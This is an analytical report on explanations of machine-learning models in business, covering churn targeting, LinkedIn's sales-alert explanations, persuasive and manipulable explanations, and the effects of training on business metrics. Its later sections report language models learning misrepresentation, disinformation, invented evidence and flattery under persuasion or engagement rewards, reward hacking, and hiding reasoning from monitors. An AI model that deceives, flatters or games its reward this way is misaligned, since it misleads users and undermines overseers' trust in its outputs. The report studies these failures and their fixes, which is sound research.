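In *Retention Futility* (2018), Ascarza used two field experiments to compare targeting customers by uplift with targeting them by risk of leaving. A North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a Middle Eastern phone company texted some customers an offer of extra credit. Ascarza reports in *Research* (2021), a Harvard Business Review article for managers, that the experiments covered more than 14,000 customers in total and found almost no overlap between those most at risk and those who responded most. At the phone company, the time since a customer's last activity predicted the risk of leaving but not the response to the offer, while data usage did predict the response.

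According to the American Marketing Association's prize announcement, *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*, the benefit of targeting by response instead of risk was 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points less churn. In some cases, targeting the customers most at risk increased churn. The offers were randomised, but Grewal (2019), in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, notes that the comparison between the two targeting rules came from simulations on the experimental data. Neither company ran a new trial comparing the rules.

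Other companies report gains too. *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) describes a mobile provider with annual churn of 9%. Churn rose to 10% when the provider sent a retention offer to everyone, and fell to 7.8% when it used uplift to choose 30% of customers to receive the offer. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) also found that some groups of subscribers reacted badly to retention messages, and that contacting fewer people improved retention.

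Some of the reported gains look too large to accept without a new trial. *Segment Discovery* (2024) estimates that contacting the 6.5% of customers with the highest uplift would raise retention by 3.9% in relative terms, compared with contacting nobody. If that figure covers the whole customer base and half the customers would have stayed without being contacted, the message would have to raise retention by about 30 percentage points among those who received it.

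Targeting customers who are likely to leave can also work, but a company has to test whether they respond to its offer. *Target the ego or target the group*, by Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Belo, reports a randomised trial with a telecommunications company in which calling likely churners reduced their churn by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2%.

The largest of these studies, *Learning from Many Experiments* (Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer, 2026), suggests smaller gains. It analysed 140 marketing campaigns that a Middle Eastern phone company sent to about 580,000 customers over nearly two years. Almost all the campaigns had a random control group. On campaigns held back from the analysis, targeting customers by predicted effect raised revenue modestly on average and by more than 10% in some cases. Customers also responded less the more often the company contacted them, and their responsiveness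 recovered slowly.

About two thirds of the variation in the campaigns' effects came from differences between customers that the recorded features did not capture. Ebbes and colleagues could estimate these differences only because the same people had taken part in many experiments. A feature attribution can divide credit only among the model's features, so it would miss most of the reasons why one customer responds and another does not. It can also lead a business to repeat the mistake of treating a predictor as a cause. Heavy data users responded better to the phone company's offer, but getting other customers to use more data might not make them respond better.

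### Choosing what to test

An explanation can still suggest what to try. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods. They cite Zhang and Luo (2023), who used SHAP to find features that predicted whether restaurants would survive, then estimated the effects of those features with causal forests, which combine many decision trees. This analysis is stronger than reading the SHAP values alone, but when the data don't come from an experiment, it still depends on having recorded the important confounders.

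The company with 1,000 subscribers could follow up on the surprising credit for bug reports by asking its support staff who sends them. If most come from heavy users, the company could reasonably hypothesise that light users would renew more often if they got more out of the product. To test this, it could invite a random half of its 600 light users to a training session and compare renewals between the two halves, including invitees who didn't attend. With 300 people in each half and about 50% of them renewing, the difference would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the test could detect a large benefit but would probably miss a small one.

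## What happens when explanations are chosen for adoption and revenue?

LinkedIn's data scientists had models that accurately predicted which business customers would buy more, but the explanations were lists of scores for features with names like "hire_cntr_s3", which meant little to sales staff. *CrystalCandle* (Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad, 2021) describes a system that turns these lists into short sentences. LinkedIn judged the sentences by whether sales staff liked and clicked on them and by how much customers spent.

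### From feature scores to sales advice

One of the models uses more than 100 features to predict whether a customer will buy more job slots when its contract comes up for renewal. CrystalCandle explains each prediction in three steps:

1. An attribution method such as LIME or SHAP scores each feature's contribution to the prediction for that customer.
2. The software fills in sentence templates that people have written for groups of related features. For example, two features become "Views per job changed from 200 to 300 (+50%) in the last month."
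3. Each sentence gets the highest score of any feature in it. The software ranks the sentences, removes near-duplicates and shows the top few.

In one example, the sentence about views per job scores 0.6, the one about job slots already purchased scores 0.4, and the one about viewers per job scores 0.3. Staff see only the first two, because views and viewers overlap.

The sentences can give a different impression of the model than the scores do. If the model relied only on the latest number of views, staff would still read about the increase. Developers can also set thresholds. In the paper's example, a sentence about views appears only if views rose by more than 10%, so a customer whose views fell by 30% would get no such sentence, even if the fall affected the prediction most. Developers can give a feature a lower weight in the ranking if it predicts well but doesn't tell sales staff much.

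After the launch, staff found some sentences confusing. For example, "Distinct countries of job posts changed value" could refer to the countries where viewers lived or where employers were looking for candidates. The data scientists went through the sentences with sales staff and rewrote the unclear ones. Rewording like this makes an explanation easier to understand without making it less faithful, but lowering a feature's weight because staff find it uninformative can hide something the model relies on.

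### The results at LinkedIn

By the end of 2020, alerts with these sentences had reached more than 5,000 sales representatives. Ten of them answered a survey and gave the alerts an average helpfulness rating of 3.5 out of 5. Yang and colleagues compared clicks on the new alerts with clicks on older ones that followed simple rules, such as recommending a customer whose views per job had risen by more than 10%. They also ran A/B tests of the alerts for two products.

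| Measure | With CrystalCandle | Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per alert, learning products | 5.9% | 2.4% (rule-based alerts) | < 0.001 |
| Clicks per alert, hiring products | 2.3% | 1.7% (rule-based alerts) | 0.012 |
| Upsell rate, job slots | 17.0% | 14.0% (no alerts) | 0.084 |
| Spending per account, job slots | $65,733 | $32,626 (no alerts) | 0.074 |
| Upsell rate, recruiter products | 9.6% | 5.9% (no alerts) | 0.214 |
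| Spending per account, recruiter products | $25,863 | $2,908 (no alerts) | 0.071 |

Clicks per alert rose by 141% in one business line and 39% in the other. This comparison was not randomised, and the new alerts differed in how customers were chosen as well as in wording. Novelty can also attract clicks, although the researchers waited a month after launch before counting.

The A/B tests are better evidence about sales. For three months, LinkedIn showed alerts for a random part of each representative's accounts and none for the rest. The upsell rate is the share of staff-opened sales opportunities that led to a larger purchase. None of the four differences between the two groups of accounts is significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The doubled spending on job slots is hard to interpret because the standard errors in the paper (about $4,700 and $4,500) imply a p-value far below the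 reported 0.074. Some of the difference could also have come from representatives moving their time from accounts without alerts to accounts with them.

Even a clear result would not have shown that the explanations worked, because the control accounts had no alerts. The alerts contained both the names of customers to contact and the reasons for contacting them, and the names alone might have worked just as well. LinkedIn could have tested this by showing some of the recommendations without reasons.

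Neither clicks nor revenue measures whether the sentences were faithful. A rise in a customer's job views can be useful to mention in a sales call whether or not the model relied on it. One representative said the sentences helped to "tell a story to a customer". This benefit comes from convenient access to customer data and would remain even if the explanation of the model were wrong. The tests also did not measure whether customers needed what they bought.

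### Persuading people or helping them judge

Research on recommender systems distinguishes persuasive explanations, which make people more likely to accept an item, from effective ones, which help people judge how much they will like it. Sales figures tend not to separate the two effects. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022) connects persuasion with the provider's profit and better-informed decisions with the user's benefit.

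Researchers can measure both by asking people to rate an item twice, once from the explanation alone and again after trying the item or reading a full description of it. If someone expects to give a film 4 stars and gives it 3 after watching it, the explanation oversold the film by 1 star. An average gap near zero suggests the explanations were effective, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In *Concentrating on the Impact* (2023), the average gap was −0.1 overall, but +0.2 in one of the two domains studied and −0.3 in the other.

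In *Do Social Explanations Work?*, Sharma and Cosley (2013) tested explanations such as "7 of your friends like this". They showed 237 people the names and photos of unfamiliar musicians, each with one of five such explanations, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to look the musician up. At least three days later, 175 of them listened to songs by some of the musicians and rated how much they liked them.

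People's interest in a musician averaged 2.71 when they were shown a close friend's name and the number of other friends who liked the musician, compared with 2.08 when they were shown a random friend's name. After listening, they rated the music almost the same, at 4.63 and 4.57. Initial interest had a correlation of only 0.17 with later rating, and so explained about 3% of the variation in ratings. Everyone saw some explanation, so the experiment did not test whether people would have predicted their own taste better without one. But the results show that a company could increase clicks by naming close friends, without recommending music that people like more.

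Other studies also suggest that social information persuades people. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) found conflicting results overall, but the explanations that persuaded people were mainly based on information such as other people's ratings. In *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024), explanations based on similar users' ratings were slightly more persuasive. Those based on an item's content helped people judge its quality slightly better, but the differences in how well people judged quality were not significant.

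A company can now train a language model to write whatever sells, but it can also slant an explanation just by choosing which true statements to include. In *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023) asked 129 people to choose repeatedly among three films they had not seen. Recommender algorithms had estimated from each person's ratings of other films which of the three would suit them best and which least. Each film's explanation consisted of four short remarks from real reviews. Neutral explanations had two positive and two negative remarks, and slanted ones had more of one kind.

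| Explanations shown | Chose the most suitable film | Chose the least suitable film |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 26% |
| Neutral for all three films | 40% | 32% |
| Positive slant for the least suitable film | 36% | 38% |
| Negative slant for the least suitable film | 50% | 21% |

Each percentage has a margin of error of about six to nine points, so the small differences may be due to chance. The slant still had a clear effect. People chose the least suitable film 38% of the time when the remarks about it were mostly positive and 21% when they were mostly negative. Even neutral explanations did not help people find the most suitable film. The algorithms estimated suitability, and nobody watched the films, so the experiment measured changes in choices but not later disappointment.

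### Choosing among true explanations

A provider has a similar choice when it explains a model's decision. A counterfactual explanation identifies changes to the inputs that would have led to a different decision, and several changes may each be enough. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant but would have approved the loan if the applicant had paid off a credit card, asked for a smaller loan or held a savings account with the lender. All three explanations are faithful. The applicant may find it easiest to ask for a smaller loan, but the lender earns more if the applicant opens an account.

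In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou show how much choice a provider can have over which explanation to give. They applied ten counterfactual methods to one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One method found no explanation. Of the other nine, one changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. By switching methods, the provider could include any feature in the explanation.

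A provider can also change a method's settings, or choose among the results that some methods return for the same decision. This freedom is useful when the provider and the recipient of the explanation want the same thing. For example, a developer looking for a model's faults can learn from several explanations, and loan applicants can benefit from seeing more than one way to get a loan.

However, the interests of those who provide explanations and those who receive them often differ. Jessica Hullman, describing a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike Luxburg, notes that a lender has little reason to reveal why it refused a loan, because applicants could then make the smallest change that reverses the decision. Goethals and colleagues describe other conflicts. A hospital might favour explanations that support expensive treatments, while an insurer might favour ones that support cheap treatments.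 A lender could suggest changes that qualify an applicant for the interest rate most profitable to the lender. A provider could also give helpful suggestions to the applicants it wants and impractical ones to everyone else. Dishonest providers can also choose explanations that hide discrimination from auditors.

The paper does not document companies carrying out any of these scenarios. But a rule requiring only a technically correct explanation would not prevent most of them. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree which methods providers should use in which situations, with independent audits. Until then, they would require providers to disclose their method and settings, which would make it harder to change either from case to case.

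### Selling advertising beside explanations

*Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes a way to make money directly from explanations. In its example, a job applicant learns that Python experience would have led to an interview, and sees an advertisement for a Python course next to this explanation. Advertisers bid for the space in an automatic auction, and the employer receives a share of the revenue.

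The argument for the proposal is reasonable. Most job applicants hear little or nothing about why an employer rejected them, and companies have little financial reason to tell them. Advertising could pay for the explanations, and a relevant course might help the applicant. But the employer would have a reason to prefer explanations that attract expensive advertisements. If business schools bid more than providers of Python courses, the employer could tell the applicant to get an MBA, even if learning Python would be enough.

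The paper simulates this conflict with a model trained on German credit data. It assumes that advertisers pay ten times as much for four of the features, including housing and employment, and that rejected applicants click more often than accepted ones. It then scales the results up to about 75.5 million credit card applications a year in the United States.

| What the lender does | Advertising revenue per year | Increase |
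|---|---|---|
| Uses the method's standard explanations | $4.5 million | – |
| Favours explanations with valuable features | $9.4 million | 110% |
| Adds a valuable but unnecessary feature | $11.2 million | 151% |
| Rejects more applicants | $14.7 million | 229% |
| Adds the unnecessary feature and rejects more applicants | $45.1 million | 907% |

The percentages depend heavily on the assumed prices, and the revenue is small. Even $45.1 million is only about 60 cents per application, and the simulation leaves out the profit a lender loses by turning away good customers. A lender would therefore rarely gain by rejecting them. Lenders are more likely to be tempted to choose a more valuable explanation, because doing so costs them almost nothing. Rejecting people is also more attractive to organisations that lose little by it, such as the paper's example of a company that advertises fake jobs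 to show advertisements to everyone it rejects.

### Explanations that people would rather not see

People who use a model may also have reasons to avoid a good explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. An AI predicted the borrowers' risk of default. Participants could follow its recommendation and approve only one of two loans, or override it and approve both. Many could also choose whether to see an explanation of the prediction.

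Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid. Those whose pay depended on repayment were more likely to ask for the AI's prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the study. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes an earlier version of the paper, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the predictions, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations.

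Participants seem to have avoided what the explanation might reveal about race and gender. Chan found that the difference between the two pay groups faded when the experiment presented explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics. When participants learned that the AI had penalised borrowers who were female or not white, they were more likely to override its recommendation, by 7.4 percentage points according to Altiorem. Avoiding the explanation let people follow the profitable recommendation without knowing that it was discriminatory.

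Before the experiment began, Chan publicly registered participants' choices to see the prediction and the explanation as the main outcomes in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025). This makes it less likely that the result came from searching the data for a pattern. However, the participants were recruited online for small bonuses, while professional loan officers also have legal duties and reputations to consider.

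If professionals behave similarly, a company that keeps only the explanations that its staff open most often may drop the ones that reveal discrimination. Low demand does not show that an explanation is useless, even when the explanation raises no moral problem. In a second experiment, participants predicted whether a borrower had repaid a loan that the AI rated as high risk. They could pay to learn whether the rating was due to a two-year gap in employment.

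Participants then learned, free of charge, that the borrower had spent those two years studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because a rating based on the gap would now probably be too pessimistic. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. When a short tutorial showed them how to combine the two pieces of information, the amount rose by 23.7%. Companies therefore have good reason to promote explanations and make them easier to use, provided they also check whether decisions improve.

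## What does training on a business metric do to a language model?

LinkedIn's data scientists rewrote confusing sales sentences by hand. A company that uses a language model can automate this kind of revision. The model writes two messages, an audience picks one, and training makes the model more likely to write messages like the one picked. If the audience picks messages with false claims more often, the model will learn to make false claims.

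### Competing for customers, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried this with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic products, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

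GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages about the same item, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages. The characters did not see the source, so they could not check the messages against it.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the message that most characters preferred, discards the other and trains the model to write the winner. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what the characters wrote:

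loss = −log P(winning message | source) − λ Σᵢ log P(reasonᵢ | source, both messages)

Here *i* indexes the 20 characters, and λ, the weight of the second term, was 1. The first term falls as the model gives the winning message a higher probability, and the second falls as it predicts the audience's reasons better. These reasons explain why the metric moved and can identify the sentence that persuaded someone, whereas a win only shows that the pitch as a whole worked.

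Each trained model competed against its untrained version, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. In the table, "outcomes" means rejection fine-tuning and "reasons" means text feedback. Figures in brackets are relative changes.

| Measure | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, outcomes | Qwen, reasons | Llama, untrained | Llama, outcomes | Llama, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: comparisons won | 50% | 50.1% | 50.5% | 50% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
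| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Elections: comparisons won | 50% | 52.4% | 53.0% | 50% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Elections: populism | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
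| Social media: comparisons won | 50% | 55.4% | 57.5% | 50% | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

The 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts is an increase from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post said 80. Llama's posts also won more often after training but contained less disinformation than before, so more engagement does not always require more disinformation. All the other harms in the table became more common in both models.

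Some of the increases are too small to mean much. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is a change from about 23 pitches to 27. GPT-4o checked the pitches for misrepresentation three times, and in two of those runs the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. The paper's abstract also combines results from different models or methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales, from the Llama model that learned from outcomes, with the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from the Llama model that learned from reasons. Its election figures combine a gain by Llama with harms by Qwen. The social media figures all come from the same model.

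The checks are also rough. A message counts as disinformation if it contains any number missing from the source, so the check misses false claims without numbers and flags true numbers that the model added. The populism check flags charged phrases such as "take back", which a candidate may use sincerely. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 88 of 100 examples. El and Zou did not train a model on randomly chosen messages, so the effect of the audience's preferences cannot be separated from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

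### Do the audience's reasons make things worse?

Learning from reasons did slightly more harm overall than learning from outcomes alone. The harm was more common with reasons in six of the table's ten combinations of model and harm, equally common in one and less common in three. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town, the counts were seven, one and two.

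Adding reasons to the training also raised the win rate slightly on social media, where it averaged 55.0% over the two models, compared with 54.1% for training on outcomes alone. In sales the two methods were almost equal. Part of this advantage may come from style, since a language model may prefer text that resembles its own, and learning to predict GPT-4o mini's comments could teach another model to write like it. When El and Zou trained GPT-4o mini itself for the original audience, adding reasons gave no advantage.

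The harms depended on the audience. With the second audience, misrepresentation and populism still rose by an average of 18.0% and 19.3%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%.

### A test with real people

El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one by the untrained Llama and one by the Llama that had learned from reasons. They preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that the simulated audience can predict what attracts real readers, at least for electronic products.

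The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests. The calculation treats the 925 answers as independent, but they came from 38 people and concerned 49 products. The test also measured only which description people found more persuasive, not whether they preferred descriptions with false claims or how they would react after receiving the product. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented details, which might reduce the harm.

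### Rewarding a change of belief

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model rewarded directly for persuasion, in a setting where the researchers could check each claim. They used records of 1,221 trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. The model plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. It argues its case over three rounds to a second model, which plays a juror and reports the probability of guilt after each round. The prosecutor's reward is the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

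Wei and colleagues trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A stubborn juror started at 10%. Before training, the smaller model raised this by 49 percentage points on average and the larger one by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, close to the maximum of 90. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In a case about a stolen bag of clothes, for example, the trained model cited invented surveillance video from a pub. The models also invented more claims when they played a home seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not trained in.

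The reward explains much of this. Suppose an honest argument raises the juror's probability from 10% to 60%, for a reward of 0.5. If adding an invented witness raises it to 90% instead, the reward is 0.8. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 transcripts to see which strategies were linked to larger changes in the juror's belief, adjusting for the case, the model and its instructions. Distorting evidence, telling the juror what to conclude and inventing facts had some of the strongest links, though some legitimate strategies, such as logical argument, were linked to larger changes too. The reward does not distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion, so training can strengthen whichever the model finds most easily.

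The juror was instructed that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, which made inventing evidence especially effective. There was also no defence lawyer to object. The results therefore apply more to audiences who cannot check what they read, such as shoppers comparing two advertisements, than to sceptical ones.

### Changing the reward

Wei and colleagues next gave the models a list of 31 permitted strategies and 11 forbidden ones. This initially reduced the number of forbidden strategies per trial by 6.2% in the smaller model and 13.8% in the larger one. Fine-tuning the models on honest arguments written by GPT-5.4 mini reduced the number further. But when the researchers rewarded only belief change, the models quickly went back to using forbidden strategies, even though their written reasoning referred to the rules.

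A changed reward had a more lasting effect:

reward = final belief − initial belief − 0.3 × number of forbidden strategies used

In the example above, the argument with the invented witness now earns 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, the same as the honest one. A second forbidden strategy would reduce that to 0.2.

Combining the list, the honest examples and the new reward reduced the smaller model's use of forbidden strategies by 72.1% after 200 training steps, and the larger model's by 60.5%. Their effect on the juror's belief still grew, by 31.0% for the smaller model and 48.5% for the larger, but this was less than the increases of about 76% and 132% from rewarding belief alone. Without the honest examples, the use of forbidden strategies fell by just over 55% in both models, and the effect on belief grew by about 27%.

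Most of the improvement came from less coercion, while distortion and invention were harder to reduce. One possible reason is that the penalty counts each strategy only once per trial, so it doesn't increase if a model invents more facts after the first. Another language model detected the forbidden strategies, both to calculate the penalty and to grade the results, so the trained models may partly have learned to avoid detection. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its judgements on 30 transcripts, including some from models trained with the penalty, so avoiding detection is less likely to explain the whole improvement.

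### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

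OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

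Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of *w* and the main reward has a weight of 1 − *w*, the honest answer's total reward is 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering answer's total is higher once *w* exceeds one third, so a small increase in *w* from 0.3 to 0.4 would change which answer training favours.

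Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the fault because it measured user ratings, preferences between two answers and usage, and flattery that earned a higher reward in training could also improve these results.

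In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised changes to training and more user testing before release. A few days later, it said it was adding tests for flattery to its release process and would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI did not include the reward weights or the test results in these accounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

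### Can explanations show what a reward teaches?

Reading the model's reasoning may not be enough to catch such a fault. The prosecutor models reasoned about the rules and then broke them. During training, they also became worse at recognising claims they had invented, so some of the false claims were probably mistakes rather than lies. When Wei and colleagues trained the models to recognise invented claims, they became almost perfect at it but used forbidden strategies about as often as before. Penalising the reasoning can also make a model hide what it is doing.

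Biddulph and Carroll propose a different kind of explanation in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. They leave the model's parameters alone and let the reward shape its instructions instead, using the method from *GEPA* (2025):

1. The model answers many training questions using an initial set of instructions.
2. A reward function scores the answers.
3. A second language model reads the answers and scores, then proposes better instructions.
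4. The process repeats, keeping the instructions that earn the most.

If the model learns a way to exploit the reward, it should appear in the final instructions, where people can read it.

Biddulph and Carroll tested this with three deliberately exploitable rewards. The first rewarded the model for following hints towards wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. The second came from another language model, which graded word puzzles and could be swayed by the first model's comments on its own work, so the first model gained by sounding confident. The third rewarded the model for agreeing with false beliefs, but only when a user's history showed uncritical trust in AI.

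For this last reward, the optimised instructions told the model to look through the user's history. If the user usually checked advice with professionals, the model should dispute the belief. If the user usually followed advice without question, it should confirm the belief and cite things like hidden surveillance technology. Models trained on the same reward with reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they treated trusting users differently. In all three tests, instructions that led to frequent exploitation of the reward described the exploitation in a significant majority of cases. The reasoning of reinforcement-learning models that exploited the reward about as often described it less consistently.

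Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the exploitative instructions and keep the rest. With the edited instructions, the model generally earned less of the flawed reward, exploited it less often and did better on the task the researchers cared about. Deleting a sentence is also much simpler than finding and removing the same behaviour in a network's parameters.

The method has drawbacks. In two of the three tests, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, although showing the optimiser answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning narrowed the gap. The instructions may also omit an exploit that the model used before optimisation began. Some exploits survived the deletions. For example, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" still led the model to confirm false beliefs, although less often than the full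 instructions had.

People can read such an instruction without foreseeing its effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a deployed system whose written reasons were graded by a language model. A change to the instructions raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the grader's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. A reviewer could easily have mistaken this change for harmless advice on style. In an experiment in *GEPA*, adding distracting text to the instructions cut a model's accuracy on competition maths problems from 76% to 10%, even though the instructions still described the task correctly.

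The search for better instructions can also make performance worse. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues started GEPA from defective instructions for school maths problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. They also found it hard to interpret how the search reached its results.

Some researchers apply the explanation to the reward instead. *IR³* (2026) proposes splitting an estimate of the reward into a legitimate part and a part that encourages exploitation. Developers could then train on the legitimate part alone or subtract the other part as a penalty.

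Readable instructions can also help developers repair a reward before they use it for training. In Biddulph and Carroll's tests, the instructions showed that the developer should remove the misleading hints from the questions and hide the model's comments from the grader. A company that plans to reward thumbs-up ratings could first optimise instructions for those ratings and check whether the highest-scoring ones tell the model to agree with everyone. Biddulph and Carroll have not yet shown that this works with the more complicated rewards companies use.

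## How can a team tell a real improvement from a better score?

A score can rise without any real improvement, as the pass rate did in Wahi's study. A subtler problem is that a model can really improve after a change that used explanations, but for some other reason. Such a change usually involves extra data, training or tuning, any of which can help by itself. To measure what the explanation added, a team needs to compare the changed model with one that received the same extra work without a useful explanation.

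### Replacing the explanation with a random one

In visual question answering, a model answers questions about a picture. Models often guess from the question alone, since "yes" is usually the right answer to questions that begin "Is there a...". The methods HINT and SCR try to prevent this by training the model to respond more strongly to the parts of the picture that people consider relevant. Both raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points on VQA-CP, a benchmark in which the usual answers differ between the training and test questions.

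Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with useless marks.

| Parts of the picture marked as relevant | HINT accuracy | SCR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No marks (ordinary model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Those chosen using human input | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| The irrelevant parts | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random parts | 48.1% | 49.1% |

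A penalty that used no marks and pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training questions reached 48.9%. All these methods lowered accuracy on the training questions, which suggests that they made the model less likely to give the usual answers. This helps on VQA-CP but not elsewhere. On a related benchmark where the usual answers stay the same, HINT and SCR with human marks reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

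The marks may have been poor. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such experiments hide the benefit of good marks, because many questions lack the visual information needed to answer them. In one dataset, a common method for finding relevant objects selected an average of 5.4 per question, and more than half were irrelevant. A tie with random marks therefore shows that these marks did not help, but better ones still might.

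The same control can also support a method. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* reports that, on handwritten digits with a planted square, the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues raised test accuracy by 19.9 points with correct marks and by only 3.3 with arbitrary ones. Another penalty, CDEP, raised it by 18.2 points with correct marks and 17.8 with arbitrary ones, so almost none of its gain depended on the marks being correct.

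The content of written explanations can account for only part of the improvement they bring. In *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), language models learned a classification task better from real explanations than from random words, but most kinds of random words still worked better than no explanation. Comparing only against ordinary fine-tuning would therefore overstate the value of the content. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) looked at explanations used as examples in a prompt, and found that swapping them within a subject had mixed effects, while taking them from another subject consistently reduced accuracy.

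Researchers can test interpretability tools this way too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared normal sparse autoencoders with ones trained while some of their parts were kept random or close to random. For interpretability, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 and the normal ones 0.90. For editing a model's behaviour, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. A team therefore cannot tell from a normal autoencoder's scores alone whether its features mean anything.

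### Spending the same effort without explanations

Annotators who mark relevant words could label more examples instead. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared these two uses of their time, starting with 1,000 labelled film reviews and a classifier that predicted whether a review was positive. Labelling another review took about 141 seconds, while highlighting the words that supported a known label took about 110. Training then penalised the classifier if its attributions differed from the highlights.

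On reviews from other sources, 30 minutes spent highlighting 16 reviews helped about as much as 24 hours spent adding 615 new labels. Joshi and colleagues suggest that small numbers of new labels helped little because they came from different annotators than the original ones.

With 48 hours of work, extra labelling did better than highlighting on contrast sets, which contain reviews that people have edited to change their meaning. The classifier got an original review and all its edited versions right 77.1% of the time after extra labelling, compared with 73.4% after highlighting. This comparison puts highlighting at a disadvantage, because annotators would have finished highlighting all 1,000 reviews after about 31 hours. The results also varied considerably between training runs, so a team should repeat the comparison with its own data and budget.

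### Testing under distribution shift

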